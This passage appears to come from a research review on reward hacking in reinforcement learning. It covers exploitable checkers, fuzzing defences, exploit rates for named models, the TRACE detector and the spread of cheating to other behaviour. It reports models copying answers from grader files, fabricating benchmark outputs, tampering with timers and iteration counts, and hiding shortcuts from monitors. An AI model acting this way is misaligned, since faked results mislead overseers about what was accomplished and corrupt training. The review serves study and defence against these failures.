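A checker can make many mistakes without ruining training, as long as the model can't learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies and finds that whether the model can learn to cause mistakes matters more than how often the checker makes them. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger for wrongly accepting answers worked only half the time,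 the model didn't exploit it.

Models don't always exploit a gap in the tests, even a systematic one. The review describes a coding experiment in which incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points while accuracy on separate tests barely changed. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 updates.

Occasionally using a trusted checker is a weak remedy for an error that the model can trigger. In the arithmetic experiments, preventing the collapse required the trusted checker on every second update, and the model still kept producing the trigger. Fixing the checker before training is better. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, which means giving the checker many awkward answers and comparing its decisions with those of a stricter version. Each disagreement points to a possible bug. The prototype covers mathematical answers, tool calls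 and small coding tasks.

The missing check can be as basic as whether a file is valid. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), agents had to produce office documents, and some submitted plain text with a Word file extension. The judge read only the text and gave partial credit. In one model's training run, the reward collapsed after update 40, but it rose steadily when any invalid file received zero.

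A designer can also keep a second verifier out of the reward and use it only to monitor training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The scores it gave dropped steeply near the end, and training eventually collapsed. This exposed the failure of a small learned verifier that had done well on a fixed test set. The monitoring verifier can also be wrong, and some exploits pass both verifiers. For most optimisation problems, an independently written second checker would take little effort to write and be more reliable than a language model.

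According to *Checking the Checkers*, only seven of the 58 studies tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Their results may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

### Gaming the reference or the measurement

The reference is especially vulnerable when the model's own answers determine it. Rahman and colleagues treated the most common of 16 answers as correct. Training went well at first but collapsed after 150 updates, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

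An agent that can run commands and open files may be able to reach the reference directly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly. In one, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a grader file that already listed them and copied the list.

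DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited a checking script that only checked for three numbers and a model file. After reading the script, it made up the numbers and created an empty file. Models also tampered with measurements. One model's reasoning was that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. Some GPU programs exploited the same kind of weakness by postponing their work until the timer had stopped.

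For seven of the models, the table shows the share of runs with an exploit. The harder versions needed about twice as many steps to solve honestly but had no new loopholes.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
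| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models, though the small increases for individual models could be due to chance. Models seem more inclined to take shortcuts as tasks get harder to solve properly, which is a concern for NP-hard problems. Tasks about making programs faster had the highest rates overall.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining, so the gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. Their later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

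Simple precautions reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted file access, tightened the output checks and added checks on each step. Task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The 6.5% may include other runs, because the published rates for the 13 models on standard tasks average only 4.6%. For an optimisation reward, the same approach means keeping the reference values, the scoring code and the timer where the model can't read or change them, but this doesn't stop a model from packing item 0 alone.

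### Detecting exploits from reasoning effort

Reading a model's reasoning catches some exploits. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning explicitly explained 72% of their exploits, often presenting them as sensible ways to save time. A monitor that looks for such explanations would have missed the rest.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduce TRACE, a method that measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer at each one and records the average reward. A model that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning before it can answer correctly, while one that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost from the start. TRACE scores each response by the area under the curve of reward against reasoning length, and flags it if the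 score is above the average for the model before training.

The team tested TRACE by planting loopholes. Some prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem number, and some checkers accepted any negative number or any program containing the word "else". In one mathematics test with leaked answers, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. When the team grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, the model correctly identified the problem numbers that leaked the answers.

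These loopholes were simpler than most real ones. The threshold also assumes that the model wasn't exploiting anything before training. A model that reasons for too long on easy problems gets a suspicious score without cheating. TRACE has nothing to cut if a model writes no reasoning. The team had to leave out one small coding model for this reason, and the subsequence model that stopped reasoning would have posed the same problem. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hide their shortcuts.

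For a three-part score, it would make sense to draw a separate TRACE curve for each term. A model can produce a feasible tour without any reasoning by visiting the cities in numerical order, so finding one early is not suspicious. It would be suspicious for the model to find a near-optimal tour of 50 cities after a few words of reasoning.

### Whether learned exploits spread to other behaviour

Some evidence suggests that a model that learns to cheat on tests also behaves worse elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat, but not those that didn't, became more willing to do harm in unrelated scenarios, such as framing a colleague. This agrees with an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In both studies, telling the model during training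 that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented the spread, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their replication. Training the model beforehand on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable made the spread worse. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and the cheating was blatant. A model that packs item 0 alone follows all the rules it was given, so its habit may not spread similarly.
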